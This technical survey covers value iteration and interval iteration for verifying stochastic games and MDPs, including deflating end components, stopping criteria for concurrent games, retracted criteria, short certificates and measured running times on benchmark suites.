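The rule can fail if T is not an end component. For example, the state p alone has no adversary exit, so the rule would set U(p) to 0, below the true value of 0.2. The lemma in the 2022 paper covers arbitrary sets of states, which is too general, but the algorithm applies it only to end components.

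The upper bounds also give the controller a policy. In every round, U is an *inductive upper bound*, meaning that no Bellman update would raise any of its values. As with solutions of the Bellman equations, a controller that always takes the action with the lowest U therefore keeps the risk from the start at or below U(start), whatever the adversary does. Even a verifier who stops early gets a memoryless controller policy whose risk in the model stays within the reported bound. Finding a policy for the adversary takes an extra step, because an adversary that follows L may wait forever without reaching an unsafe state. Kelmendi and colleagues add a backward search from the unsafe states, so that the adversary picks only actions that also bring it closer to one.

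### Why the two bounds meet

L converges to V, as in ordinary value iteration. We must prove that U does too. Suppose it does not. Let U\* be its limit, and let X be the set of states where the excess U\* − V is largest.

An action that can lead out of X averages over at least one state with a smaller excess, so its excess is smaller than that of the states in X. For the adversary, such an action has a lower U\* than the state it starts from, so it cannot be the action that keeps U\* high. For the controller, such an action has a higher value than the state it starts from, so it is not optimal. The excess in X therefore depends on actions that stay in X, which is possible only if X contains an end component. Kelmendi and colleagues show that X contains a simple end component Z that the controller can leave only by suboptimal actions.

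After enough rounds, L is close enough to V to show that these actions are suboptimal. The algorithm excludes them, finds an end component within Z and lowers U there to its value at the adversary's best exit. That value is strictly below U\*, so U would fall below its limit, which is impossible.

The journal version repairs a gap in the last step of the original proof, which assumed that one more round of the algorithm leaves the limit unchanged. This is not obvious, because the components the algorithm deflates depend on L, and a better L can lead it to skip one it deflated earlier. Kelmendi and colleagues argue that the selected actions eventually stop changing. The proof also works without this assumption. A game has only finitely many end components, so the algorithm deflates at least one of those inside Z infinitely often, and the bounds from those rounds alone give the contradiction.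 For the same reason, the algorithm need not deflate in every round. Finding end components takes time, and in most of their experiments Kelmendi and colleagues deflated only every tenth round.

The theorem guarantees that the algorithm stops for every positive tolerance, but it does not bound the number of rounds. Haddad and Monmege's bound does not apply because it requires play to leave every end component, and players can stay in an end component that has not been collapsed.

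### Guarantees before 2018

Until then, value iteration on these games gave a guarantee only after γ² rounds, where γ grows exponentially with the size of the game. The known method then rounded the result to the nearest multiple of 1/γ. This gave the exact value because the values are fractions with bounded denominators, so a close enough approximation determines them. The user could not ask for a rougher guaranteed answer in less time.

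For MDPs, Haddad and Monmege quote γ = d^(4M), where d is the largest denominator among the transition probabilities and M the number of transitions. They note that the paper from which they take the figure gives no proof of it. In the merged two-state example, where d = 3 and M = 5, it requires 3⁴⁰ rounds, or about 12 billion billion. Their own bound for exact values, based on interval iteration, is

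$$8N^3\left\lceil (1/\eta)^N\log_2 d\right\rceil$$

for N states, which gives 9,288 rounds for the same example. This is still exponential in N.

Another approach was to change the game by giving every action a tiny extra probability of leading to a safe end. Play must then eventually end, so value iteration has an error bound, as it does with discounting. But recovering the original value requires an extremely small extra probability. According to Kelmendi and colleagues, a game with 27 states already needs a probability below standard machine precision.

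Unlike these methods, deflating gives an interval that is valid at any time. Its worst case may still be exponential, but the user can see after every round how much remains undetermined.

### Updating only the states that simulated runs visit

Since both bounds are valid in every round, an algorithm can also choose which states to update. States that it has never visited simply keep the bounds 0 and 1. Kelmendi and colleagues use this in a variant that explores the game by simulation, extending an earlier method for MDPs. Each round has three steps:

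1. The algorithm simulates a run from the starting state. In adversary states, it picks the action with the highest U, and in controller states the one with the lowest L. Chance determines the next state. The run ends at an unsafe state, or when it appears to be stuck in an end component. The test for this is crude: a run counts as stuck when it is longer than twice the number of states explored so far.
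2. If the run got stuck, the algorithm looks for end components among the states on the run and deflates them.
3. It applies Bellman updates to the visited states only, from the last to the first. On a path of n moves that ends in a certain collision, a single backward pass carries the number 1 to the start, whereas ordinary value iteration needs n rounds.

Choosing actions by these bounds lets the algorithm skip parts of the game. Suppose the adversary has two actions. One leads to certain collision, and the other, b, leads to a safe end with probability 1/2 and otherwise into a region with billions of states. Once a run has reached the safe end, U for b is at most 1/2, while the upper bound for the other action is still 1, so later runs never choose b. The algorithm can determine the value at the start without entering the region.

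Kelmendi and colleagues prove that this variant stops with probability 1 and that its bounds are always valid. The randomness affects only how long it runs, so the result is a guaranteed interval rather than a statistical estimate. The variant explored an average of 751 of the 10,490,495 states in a model of the FireWire protocol, but nearly all of the states in a small network protocol model (965 of 1,038).

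This variant of the method performs badly on the chain where the usual stopping rule failed. With 41 states, a run from the middle state takes about 1.6 million moves on average to reach either end, but the variant cuts off every run after about 80 moves. It treats the long run as a sign of an end component, finds nothing to deflate and starts again. It did not finish within the 15-minute time limit.

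### Guessing the upper bound

Value iteration from below often gives a good answer, but no proof that the answer is good. Hartmanns and Kaminski (2019), in *Optimistic Value Iteration*, therefore proposed a method for MDPs that computes only L at first, guesses U from it and then checks the guess.

The algorithm runs ordinary value iteration until it meets the usual stopping rule, then adds a margin to every value to guess an upper bound. If a Bellman update raises none of the guessed values, the guess is a valid, inductive upper bound. If the update raises all of them, or if the guess falls below the lower bound L, the algorithm rejects the guess, resumes value iteration from below with a smaller tolerance, and then makes a new guess. If some values rise and others fall, it keeps updating the same guess.

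In their worked example, the adversary maximises the probability of reaching a target. The true value is 0.5 at the start and 0.4 in an end component of two further states. With a tolerance of 0.05, the usual rule stops after four rounds, when L at the start is 0.42:

| After round | L at start | Guess at start | Guess after one update | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 0.420 | 0.470 | 0.476 | rejected |
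| 9 | 0.474 | 0.524 | 0.519 | accepted |

The first guess was too low. The second guess passes because the update lowers it at the start and leaves it at 0.45 in the end component.

The guess of 0.45 shows why the method needs no collapsing. Further updates would never lower it to the true value of 0.4, because each of the two states keeps the other's value at 0.45. But the guess only has to be a valid upper bound, not converge, and it is within the chosen margin of 0.05 from the start. On a slow model, guesses can fail many times, and Hartmanns and Kaminski concede that the method may then be slower than interval iteration. Azeem and colleagues cite a 2022 extension to turn-based games. The check is as valid there as in an MDP, since the argument for inductive upper bounds allows for both players.

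### An upper bound from a geometric series

Interval iteration is slow when play is likely to return to the same state. Suppose a state leads to a collision with probability 0.01, to a safe end with probability 0.01 and back to itself with probability 0.98. The risk of collision is 1/2, but Azeem and colleagues report that interval iteration needs 682 rounds to compute it to a precision of one millionth, because each round removes only 2% of the gap between the upper and lower bounds.

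Sound value iteration, which other researchers introduced for MDPs in 2018, avoids this by storing two different numbers for each state: the probability reach(s) of a collision within k moves, and the probability stay(s) that play is still undecided after k moves. If u is an upper bound on the value of every undecided state, then

$$V(s)\;\le\;\mathrm{reach}(s)+\mathrm{stay}(s)\cdot u$$

In a Markov chain, these numbers also give u. Let v be the highest value of any undecided state. For the state with this value, the inequality gives v ≤ reach + stay · v, so v ≤ reach/(1 − stay). This bound is the sum of a geometric series, as if play returned to the worst state every k moves for another attempt. The largest such ratio over all undecided states is a valid u, and the smallest is a lower bound by the same argument. In the example, both ratios are 0.01/0.02 = 1/2 after one round, so the bounds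 are equal and the method stops.

When players have choices, the ratio alone can be wrong because the best action may depend on the value of u. The algorithm therefore never lowers u past the point where the players' chosen actions would stop being best. Azeem and colleagues extended the method to turn-based games. In one small game with a loop of this kind, it needed 2 rounds, compared with 685 for interval iteration.

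End components are a problem here too. If the adversary chooses to stay in one, reach is 0 and stay is 1 in every round, so the ratio is undefined. Deflating does not help directly, because it lowers the upper bounds of individual states, and the algorithm does not store a separate upper bound for each state. The same bound can come from many different pairs of reach and stay.

Azeem and colleagues instead force the adversary to leave each end component by the best exit according to the current bounds. They then remove the state with that exit and repeat the search in any smaller end components that remain. On its own, this procedure can cycle. In a component with two exits of equal value, each exit in turn may look better, and whichever state loses its exit reverts to reach = 0 and stay = 1. They therefore add a *delay* action, which keeps an adversary state's previous numbers for a round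 if the update would raise its upper bound. They prove that, with both changes, the algorithm stops for every tolerance and returns a result within that tolerance of the value. On models without slow probabilistic loops, their prototype needs about as many rounds as interval iteration.

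## Proofs for simultaneous moves and richer objectives

In a turn-based game, each player sees the other's last move before choosing. Two machines that steer at the same moment have no such advantage, and a model that makes them take turns can get the risk badly wrong. Chatterjee, de Alfaro and Henzinger (2012), in *Strategy Improvement for Concurrent Reachability and Safety Games*, analyse a small game that shows how far off it can be. Told as a chase, it has a robot that passes a pillar on the left or the right while a pursuer guards one side. On the unguarded side the robot gets away. If both choose right, the pursuer catches it. If both choose left, the pursuer catches it with probability 1/2, and otherwise they both choose again. With r for the risk at the start, these are the risks after each pair of choices:

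| | Pursuer guards left | Pursuer guards right |
|---|---|---|
| Robot goes left | 1/2 + r/2 | 0 |
| Robot goes right | 0 | 1 |

If the robot moves first, the pursuer always guards the side of the pillar the robot chose and eventually catches it, so the risk is 1. If the pursuer moves first, the risk is 0. If they move simultaneously and the robot goes left with probability p, the risk is p(1 + r)/2 when the pursuer guards left and 1 − p when it guards right. The robot does best when these two risks are equal, and both then equal r. This gives p = 1 − r and (1 − r)(1 + r) = 2r, so r = √2 − 1, or about 0.414.

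The robot needs real randomness for this. An adversary that knows the network can predict a neural network that always takes its top-rated action, and that network's risk here is 1.

### A matrix game in every state

In a concurrent game, every state has a table like this one, called a *matrix game*. A Bellman update fills in the table with the current numbers of the successor states and computes the risk when both players randomise as well as they can:

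$$V(s)=\min_{p}\;\max_{b}\;\sum_{a}p(a)\sum_{s'}\delta(s,a,b,s')\,V(s')$$

Here p is the controller's probability distribution over its actions a, and b is the adversary's action. A small linear program solves each matrix game. As before, the value is the least solution of the equations, and value iteration from below converges to it.

The value √2 − 1 is irrational, although every probability in the game is 0, 1/2 or 1. This rules out the old method for turn-based games, which rounded a close approximation to the nearest possible fraction.

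Unlike the adversary, the controller always has an optimal policy. This policy can be memoryless, with the controller playing an optimal mixed strategy in each state for the matrix game at the true values V. As in turn-based games, a controller that solves the matrix games for any inductive upper bound U instead of V keeps its risk at or below U. An engineer can therefore build a controller that achieves the reported bound in the model, provided that the adversary cannot predict its random choices.

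The adversary may have no optimal policy, as the next game shows.

### Hide-Run-or-Slip

*Stopping Criteria for Value Iteration on Concurrent Stochastic Reachability and Safety Games* (Marta Grobelna, Jan Křetínský and Maximilian Weininger, 2025) uses a game called Hide-Run-or-Slip. A runner behind cover wants to get home dry, and an opponent has a single snowball. Home is the target state, so in this report's terms the runner is the adversary and the thrower is the controller. If the runner hides while the controller throws, the snowball is gone and the runner gets home. If the runner runs while the controller throws, the runner gets wet and loses. If the runner runs while the controller waits, the runner gets home, stays put, or falls and gets wet, each with probability 1/3.

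| | Controller throws | Controller waits |
|---|---|---|
| Adversary runs | 0 | 1/3 + V/3 |
| Adversary hides | 1 | V |

The value is 0.5. By always waiting, the controller limits the runner to the even odds between getting home and getting wet.

If the adversary never slips, it always gets home when it runs while the controller waits, and the value is 1. An adversary that runs with probability 0.01 in each round gets home with probability at least 0.99, because the controller's best reply is to throw at once. Smaller probabilities of running bring the result closer to 1, but no policy achieves 1, and an adversary that never runs never gets home because the controller waits forever.

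With slipping, an adversary that runs with probability 1/2 in every round attains the value and gets home with probability exactly 0.5, whether the controller throws or waits. This follows from the matrix that Grobelna and colleagues give, and it contradicts their claim that the adversary can only approach the value, as in the game without slipping.

Ordinary updates from above fail here for the same reason as in turn-based games. Hiding scores 1 against a throw and U against waiting, so an upper bound of 1 never falls. In fact, every number from 0.5 to 1 solves the Bellman equation. The repair is again to lower U to the value of the best exit. If the controller keeps waiting, the adversary can leave only by running, and a run is worth at most (1 + U)/3. Deflating U to this number in every round gives:

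| Round | L | U without deflating | U with deflating | Precision gap with deflating |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 1 | 0.2500 | 1 | 0.6667 | 0.4167 |
| 2 | 0.3571 | 1 | 0.5556 | 0.1984 |
| 3 | 0.4130 | 1 | 0.5185 | 0.1055 |
| 14 | 0.4991 | 1 | 0.5000 | 0.0009 |

With one state, it is easy to see which exit counts. A general rule took researchers much longer to find.

### Two criteria that failed

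In *Termination Criteria for Solving Concurrent Safety and Reachability Games* (2008), Chatterjee, de Alfaro and Henzinger announced the first stopping criterion for concurrent games. They used value iteration to compute lower bounds on the risk. For upper bounds, they computed the exact worst-case risks of a sequence of controller policies, each at least as good as the one before. In 2012 they retracted the claim that these risks converge to the game's value.

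Their counterexample extends the pillar game. The controller starts in a corridor, where it can either enter the pillar game, which has a risk of 0.414, or go to a gate. At the gate, the adversary either sends it back to the corridor or lets it through to a place with a risk of 0.4. A controller that always goes to the gate has a risk of 0.4, because moving between the corridor and the gate forever does no harm.

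The algorithm starts with a controller that chooses at random between the gate and the pillar game. The adversary's best reply is to keep sending it back until it enters the pillar game. The corridor, gate and pillar game then all have the same risk, so changing the choice in the corridor brings no immediate improvement. A second kind of step would reveal the benefit of always choosing the gate, but the algorithm uses it only when no immediate improvement is left anywhere. The pillar game always has room for immediate improvement, because the controller's probabilities there approach their irrational optimum without reaching it. The upper bound therefore stays above 0.414, and with a tolerance of 0.01 the algorithm never stops.

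The number in the retraction, 2 − √2 or about 0.586, is a lower bound on the probability of staying safe, whose true value is 0.6. It is the worst case of an actual policy, so it cannot be too optimistic. Grobelna and colleagues instead describe this error as upper bounds that fall below the true value, which would be far more dangerous because a verifier could then certify an unsafe controller.

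Chatterjee and colleagues also gave a repair, which restricts the controller to probabilities that are fractions with denominators up to some k, and then raises k. Each k allows only finitely many policies, so the immediate improvements run out and the algorithm proceeds to the second kind of step. This yields a valid stopping criterion, but k may have to be doubly exponential in the size of the game. The 2025 criterion is therefore the first valid one for value iteration, though not the first of any kind.

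Eisentraut, Křetínský and Rotar (2019), in *Stopping Criteria for Value and Strategy Iteration on Concurrent Stochastic Reachability Games*, tried to extend deflating from turn-based games to concurrent ones. It is hard to define what counts as leaving an end component in a concurrent game. In Hide-Run-or-Slip with U = 1, an adversary that runs with probability 0.01 eventually leaves, but a single update gives it a score of 0.99, nearly all of it from hiding. As the probability of running shrinks, the score approaches 1. The supremum of the scores over all policies that leave is therefore 1, the inflated bound that deflating should remove.

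Eisentraut and colleagues recognised this difficulty, but according to the 2025 paper they still defined leaving in terms of single actions rather than randomised policies. In a three-state counterexample, their rule gives one state's exit a value of 1 when the true value is 0.2, so the upper bound there never changes.

In both cases the bounds were valid, but the proof that they converge to the same value was wrong. A user would have waited forever for a wide gap to close, but would not have received a false guarantee. An error in the proof of validity would have been worse, which is one reason to have a machine check such proofs.

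### Recursive deflating

The 2025 method fixes the definition of an exit by splitting up the matrix game. It first finds the adversary policies, such as hiding, that score best under the current U but let the controller keep play inside the component. It then finds the controller's best replies that do keep play inside, such as waiting. The exit value comes from the part of the matrix where the controller uses only those replies and the adversary uses only other actions that can lead out. In Hide-Run-or-Slip, only the entry where the adversary runs and the controller waits remains.

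In a component with several states, the adversary may be unable to reach the best exit from everywhere. The algorithm therefore lowers all states to the value of the best exit, sets aside the state that has this exit, and repeats the procedure on any end components among the remaining states. The three-state counterexample to the 2019 criterion shows the recursion at work. Its states A, B and C have exits that initially look worth 0.2, 0.7 and 0.9:

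| Pass | Component | Best exit | U at A | U at B | U at C |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| start | | | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 1 | {A, B, C} | 0.9, at C | 0.9 | 0.9 | 0.9 |
| 1 | {A, B} | 0.7, at B | 0.7 | 0.7 | 0.9 |
| 1 | {A} | 0.2, at A | 0.2 | 0.7 | 0.9 |
| 2 | {C} | 0.45, at C | 0.2 | 0.7 | 0.45 |

State C needs a second pass because the controller can block its exit worth 0.9. The adversary's remaining exit from C leads to A or B with equal probability, so it is worth (0.2 + 0.7)/2 = 0.45. The last row contains the true values.

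Grobelna and colleagues prove that the upper bounds never fall below the value and that the algorithm stops for every positive tolerance. Their convergence proof follows the one for turn-based games, but uses randomised policies in place of single actions. They left an efficient implementation, as an extension of the model checker PRISM-games, to future work.

### Doubly exponential in the worst case

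Even without the slipping, the lower bound in Hide-Run-or-Slip converges slowly. If the current bound is L, the next one is 1/(2 − L), so the bounds are 1/2, 2/3, 3/4 and so on, reaching n/(n + 1) after n rounds. Reducing the error to one thousandth takes 999 rounds, and reducing it to one millionth takes almost a million. With a tolerance of one millionth, the usual stopping rule would stop after round 1,000, when the error is still about a thousand times the tolerance.

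Value iteration on concurrent games can need a number of rounds that is doubly exponential in the number of states. For scale, 2 to the power 2ᴺ has 309 digits at N = 10. Adding an upper bound U does not help in the worst case, because every state in the known bad example has value 1, so U is exact from the start and all the rounds are spent raising the lower bound L.

Before 2025, value iteration's only guarantee was this worst-case number. With two bounds, the computation can stop as soon as they are within the chosen tolerance of each other. For Hide-Run-or-Slip, this takes 14 rounds at a tolerance of 0.001. How often practical models converge this quickly is still an open question. Value iteration could also be compared with an algorithm that Miquel Oliu-Barton published in 2021, whose running time is only singly exponential in the number of states.

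### Short certificates for near-optimal play

Checking an approximate value is a different problem from finding one. *The Computational Complexity of Concurrent Stochastic Games* (Asadi and Chatterjee, 2026) proves that approximating the value is in TFNP, the class of search problems in which a solution always exists and a computer can check a proposed one in polynomial time. The related yes-or-no problem, whether the value is at least α + ε or at most α − ε, is in both NP and coNP, so each answer has a short proof. A 2004 paper had claimed this for any fixed ε, but its proof was wrong.

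A certificate in the new proof contains a policy for each player and, for each policy, a lower and an upper bound on the values of the MDP that remains when that player follows the policy. The bounds must be within ε/2 of each other. They must also be *shrinking*, meaning that a Bellman update may not lower any lower bound or raise any upper bound. The shrinking upper bounds are inductive upper bounds, as in the turn-based case. The upper bound for the controller's policy proves that the controller can keep the risk that low, and the lower bound for the adversary's policy proves that the adversary can force it that high. One Bellman update is enough to check the bounds.

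Without a discount, this check would be unsound for lower bounds. In Hide-Run-or-Slip, a lower bound of 1 would pass, although the value is 0.5. Asadi and Chatterjee therefore switch to a discounted game, in which the Bellman equations have only one solution. The discount factor differs from 1 by only 2 to the power −2ᴮ, where B is polynomial in the size of the input, so the value barely changes.

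The main difficulty is writing the certificate down, because near-optimal policies may need probabilities as small as 2 to the power −2ⁿ, which has 2ⁿ binary digits. Asadi and Chatterjee write every number as a short sum of powers of two, some with minus signs, and store only the exponents. They can then add, multiply and compare these numbers exactly in polynomial time.

Careless rounding of the bounds can also break the inequality between a state and its successors, because two states' values may differ by a similarly tiny amount. Applying one convex function, slightly below the identity, to all the values avoids this. A convex function of an average is never more than the average of the function, so the resulting lower bounds still pass the check. A concave function does the same for the upper bounds.

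The theorem proves that a short certificate exists, but not that it can be found quickly. The theorem also depends on the tolerance. Asadi and Chatterjee show that deciding whether the value is at least 1/2, with no tolerance, is as hard as deciding whether the integer computed by a short program of additions, subtractions and multiplications is positive. That integer can have exponentially many digits. The problem is this hard even if transitions are deterministic and both players have just two actions.

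### Averages and total costs

Their results also cover long-run averages, such as the fraction of time that a robot spends with a blocked sensor. In 2023, Jan Křetínský, Tobias Meggendorfer and Maximilian Weininger published a general framework that gives interval iteration for turn-based games. It covers total rewards and long-run averages as well as reaching a state.

Objectives differ mainly in the value of staying in an end component forever. When the aim is to reach a state outside it, staying is worth 0. When the aim is to remain in a set of safe states, staying among them is worth 1, and it is the lower bound that gets stuck and needs *inflating*. For a long-run average, staying is worth the best average that a player can secure inside the component. The algorithm compares the value of staying with the value of the best exit and adjusts the bounds accordingly.

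### An alarm that must not stay unanswered

Some safety requirements cannot be stated as avoiding a bad state. For example, a robot may have to stop eventually after every alarm, with no fixed deadline. No finite record of its behaviour can prove a violation, because the robot might still stop later. A *parity objective* can express this requirement. It gives every state a whole number, called its priority, and a play satisfies the objective if the smallest priority that occurs infinitely often is even. States where the robot has yet to stop after an alarm get priority 1, and all others get 0. If the robot never stops after some alarm, only priority 1 occurs infinitely often, so the play violates the requirement.

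*Value Iteration for Stochastic Parity Games* (Phalakarn and Hasuo, 2026) presents the first interval iteration for parity objectives in turn-based games. Earlier algorithms used strategy iteration, which has to solve a whole MDP in every round. Phalakarn and Hasuo explain that the 2023 framework does not cover parity objectives because it requires the value to be the least or the greatest solution of the Bellman equations. With a parity objective, the value may be neither, since some loops are good for the controller and others are bad.

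Both kinds of loop occur in a small version of the alarm example. In the calm state, the adversary can do nothing or trigger an alarm. In the alarm state, the controller can keep working or try to stop. Stopping succeeds with probability 0.9 and ends the game. Otherwise, the brakes jam and the alarm is never answered. The value, now the probability that the controller meets the requirement, is 0.9 in both states.

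Ordinary updates leave the lower bound for the calm state at 0 because the adversary can stay there and nothing shows that staying is harmless. They leave the upper bound for the alarm state at 1 because the controller can keep working and nothing shows that doing so is a violation.

In each round, the new algorithm first applies a Bellman update to both bounds. It then keeps only the controller's actions with the highest upper bound and the adversary's actions with the lowest lower bound, and determines where each player wins with certainty in this smaller game. In suitable end components where the controller wins by staying, the adversary should leave, so the algorithm raises the lower bound to the value of the adversary's best exit. In those where the adversary wins by staying, the algorithm lowers the upper bound to the value of the controller's best exit.

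| Round | L, calm | U, calm | L, alarm | U, alarm |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| 2 | 0.9 | 1 | 0.9 | 0.9 |
| 3 | 0.9 | 0.9 | 0.9 | 0.9 |

The first round settles only the two final states, stopped and jammed. In the second, the algorithm inflates the calm state and deflates the alarm state, and the bounds meet in the third.

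## Measured errors and running times on benchmark models

The proofs show that interval iteration gives a valid interval, but not how often the usual stopping rule goes wrong on models people use, or how much longer the interval takes to compute. Researchers have measured both, and the results depend heavily on the models they chose.

### 294 results checked against reference values

Baier and colleagues ran PRISM's value iteration on 294 model-property pairs from the PRISM benchmark suite, with a tolerance of one millionth. They compared each result with the exact value if they had it, and with the result of interval iteration if they didn't. Where they had both, interval iteration achieved the promised precision.

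With the absolute version of the usual rule, 67 of the 294 results were off by more than the tolerance, 2 by more than 0.001 and none by more than 0.01. The paper's text also counts 17 errors above 0.0001, but the rows of its own table add up to 12:

| Quantity | Compared with | Results | Off by more than 0.000001 | More than 0.00001 | More than 0.0001 | More than 0.001 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
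| Probability | exact value | 87 | 25 | 12 | 3 | 0 |
| Probability | interval iteration | 97 | 9 | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| Expected total | exact value | 41 | 20 | 10 | 5 | 2 |
| Expected total | interval iteration | 69 | 13 | 9 | 3 | 0 |

The two largest errors occurred in computing expected numbers of steps for a protocol in which processes reach consensus by flipping coins. For the larger error, the exact answer is 3,267 and value iteration returned 3,266.9987, which is off by about 1,300 times the tolerance but less than a millionth of the answer. With the relative rule, value iteration stopped earlier and returned 3,262.69, more than four steps short. Interval iteration in relative mode returned 3,267.0016, which is within a millionth of the exact answer.

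Only the 184 probabilities matter for a claim about risk. Of these, 34 missed the tolerance, 13 by more than 0.00001 and 4 by more than 0.0001. An error of 0.0001 hardly matters if the limit on the risk is 0.05, but it could hide a violation if the limit is 0.00001. The relative rule did better here, since every probability it produced, however small, was within 0.1% of the reference value.

### An error handler with less than half the true probability

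In separate work, the same researchers found a much larger error. They built a simplified model of an error handler, inspired by a published scheme for hardware-assisted fault tolerance. With a tolerance of one millionth, value iteration gave a probability of 0.328597 and interval iteration gave 0.687089.

The two numbers differ by 0.358, although the last round of value iteration changed no state's number by more than a millionth. Later rounds never make larger changes than earlier ones, so value iteration would have needed at least 358,000 more rounds to reach the right answer. The constructed chain with a risk of one half fails in the same way, but its inventors designed it to. The error handler, which nobody designed to fail, is better evidence that an engineer could run into the problem by accident.

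Value iteration may plausibly converge slowly on a fault-tolerance model too. If faults are rare and the system usually recovers, play returns to the same states many times before it ends, so each round of value iteration adds very little. Many safety models have this structure because engineers try to make the unsafe event rare.

### What the benchmarks leave out

None of the 184 probabilities was off by more than 0.001. The benchmarks aren't a random sample of the models that verifiers will meet in future, however. Researchers collected them because they were available and of interest to tool developers, and many of the 294 combinations share a model and differ only in a parameter or a property. If the 184 probabilities were independent random draws from those future models, one could conclude with 95% confidence that errors above 0.001 affect fewer than about 1.6% of models. The study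 shows that moderate errors are common on ordinary models, but it gives no rate for large ones. The error handler shows that this rate isn't zero.

The sample also contains only Markov chains and MDPs. No adversary plays against a controller in any of them, so the error rates do not carry over to games.

Another gap concerns the time needed to compute upper bounds. Chatterjee, Quatmann and colleagues (2025) point out in *Fixed Point Certificates for Reachability and Expected Rewards in MDPs* that the Quantitative Verification Benchmark Set has no models with non-trivial end components. A final state that loops back to itself is an example of a trivial end component. The benchmark set is newer than the suite Baier and colleagues used, and supplied the problems for the 2019 and 2020 tool competitions.

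The absence of end components that matter makes interval iteration look faster, because the tool never has to collapse or deflate them. It does not make the usual stopping rule look better than it is, since value iteration converges from below even when end components are present. Chatterjee and colleagues added 71 models from other sources to their own experiments to fill this gap.

### The cost of an upper bound in MDPs

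A round of interval iteration updates two numbers per state instead of one, so it takes roughly twice as much computation as a round of value iteration. It may also need more rounds, either because the lower bound must rise further or because the upper bound starts too high.

The upper bound on a probability can start at 1, which is never far from the true value. Expected totals have no such built-in bound, so a tool must first compute one. Baier and colleagues tried several formulas. The crudest multiplies small transition probabilities along a path, and for roughly half of the benchmarks it gave a bound too large to store as a double-precision number. A better formula still often gave bounds several orders of magnitude too high.

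A loose initial upper bound usually mattered little. In one benchmark the number of rounds rose from 5 to 159, but elsewhere it rose at most about sixfold, and the increase was smaller still for probabilities. Each round typically removes a fixed share of the gap between the bounds. Shrinking the gap from a thousand to a millionth means covering nine powers of ten, while starting from a billion means covering fifteen. An upper bound a million times larger therefore takes only about two thirds more rounds. The largest relative increases in running time occurred on models that value iteration had solved in under a second.

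Baier and colleagues also reduced computation by splitting each model into groups of states that can all reach one another and solving the groups one at a time, starting with those closest to the end of play. The tool then stops updating states whose values are settled. This often cut the number of multiplications by a factor of ten or more for both value iteration and interval iteration.

Chatterjee and colleagues measured how much longer the model checker Storm takes when it also outputs a certificate, a list of numbers that a separate program can use to check the result. Interval iteration typically took 1.5 to 4 times as long with certificates as without. For models with up to 100,000 states, Storm usually produced a certificate within a minute. For models with more than 10 million states, it usually failed to finish within the 15-minute limit.

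Chatterjee and colleagues also tried strategy iteration with exact fractions instead of rounded numbers. Producing certificates increased its running time by less than a factor of two. Each method solved many models that the other could not, and together they produced correct certificates for 396 of 447 problems. Value iteration's speed advantage over strategy iteration was also smaller than commonly believed, which weakens the usual argument for accepting an answer without a guarantee.

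### Thousands of small components in one game

The first measurements for games come from Kelmendi and colleagues, who built their algorithms into PRISM-games, a branch of PRISM. They compared three methods: PRISM-games' own value iteration with the usual stopping rule, interval iteration with deflating, and the variant that updates only the states visited in simulated runs. The times are in seconds and include building the model.

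| Game | States | Components to deflate | Value iteration | Interval iteration | Simulation-guided variant | States it explored |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| mdsm, property 1 | 62,245 | 1 | 8 | 8 | 17 | 767 |
| mdsm, property 2 | 62,245 | 1 | 4 | 4 | 29 | 407 |
| cdmsn | 1,240 | 1 | 2 | 2 | 3 | 1,212 |
| cloud, N = 5 | 8,842 | 4,421 | 3 | 7 | 15 | 1,302 |
| cloud, N = 6 | 34,954 | 17,477 | 6 | 59 | 4 | 570 |

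On the first two games, the guarantee adds no measurable time. On the cloud model with N = 6, interval iteration takes almost ten times as long as value iteration. The model's 17,477 components explain the slowdown. They do not overlap and there is one for every two states, so they average at most two states each. None is hard to deflate, but the algorithm has to find them all again each time it deflates. Kelmendi and colleagues report that deflating took over 80% of the 59 seconds interval iteration needed on this model.

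The running time also grows quickly with the size of the model. When N increases from 5 to 6, the number of states quadruples, value iteration takes twice as long, and interval iteration takes more than eight times as long.

The simulation-guided variant avoids most of this work. On the larger cloud model it explored 570 states, under 2% of the total, and finished in 4 seconds, faster than value iteration without a guarantee. On the second mdsm property, however, it took seven times as long as the other two methods, even though it explored only 407 of 62,245 states. Kelmendi and colleagues explain that these models are so small that building them completely is quicker than exploring them by simulation.

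They conclude that the overhead of a guarantee is either negligible or offset by the simulation-guided variant. The smaller cloud model is an exception, taking 7 and 15 seconds with a guarantee and 3 without. Three games are also weak evidence for a general conclusion. A fourth game could not distinguish the methods because PRISM solved it in a preliminary graph search. In their larger set of MDP experiments, the guarantee also added little time in most cases, and collapsing and deflating took similar times.

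### Sixteen games in the 2023 competition

QComp is a friendly competition in which developers compare tools for probabilistic models. The 2019 edition tested nine tools on 100 problems, and the 2020 edition used the same problems to compare the kinds of guarantee the tools give. The report on the 2023 edition by Andriushchenko and colleagues covers 19 tools, whose results come with quite different guarantees. Ragtimer, a tool for chemical reactions, computes only a lower bound on the probability of a rare event. Statistical model checkers such as modes and FIG sample random runs, so their results come with statistical confidence instead of an interval that is certain to contain the true value.

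The report also times tools with and without a guarantee on 16 games, with a limit of ten minutes on a single processor core. The following times are in seconds:

| Game | States | PRISM-games, no guarantee | PRISM-games extension, interval iteration | PET, interval iteration | Tempest, no guarantee |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| avoid | 480,464 | 125.9 | 126.9 | 15.7 | 4.7 |
| hallway | 2,025,000 | 50.1 | 57.0 | 39.6 | 101.3 |
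| investors | 4,058,751 | 167.7 | 241.4 | 152.6 | 39.7 |
| safe_nav | 2,592,845 | 544.2 | 498.4 | 519.4 | 518.5 |
| BigMec | 20,003 | 46.9 | over 600 | 17.6 | 2.5 |
| ManyMec | 30,002 | 160.7 | over 600 | 104.3 | 16.7 |

Comparing PRISM-games with its extension gives the fairest estimate of how much running time a guarantee adds, because the two share most of their code. The extension takes between 8% less and 44% more time on the first four games. It fails to finish on the last two, which are far smaller. The first of these has one huge end component and the second has very many small ones, so a game's structure can affect running time far more than its size does.

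PET runs the same algorithm as the extension, in the same programming language and with the same code for building the game, yet it solves BigMec in under 18 seconds. Andriushchenko and colleagues attribute the difference entirely to engineering. In all six rows, PET is also faster than PRISM-games running without a guarantee. A slow run of interval iteration may therefore reflect a poor implementation more than the extra computation a guarantee requires.

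Optimistic value iteration, which guesses the upper bound and needs no deflation, took 49.5 seconds on BigMec, hardly longer than value iteration alone, but ran out of time on ManyMec. Another variant of interval iteration, "widest path", took 73.5 seconds on BigMec but was the only method in the extension to finish ManyMec, in 460.4 seconds.

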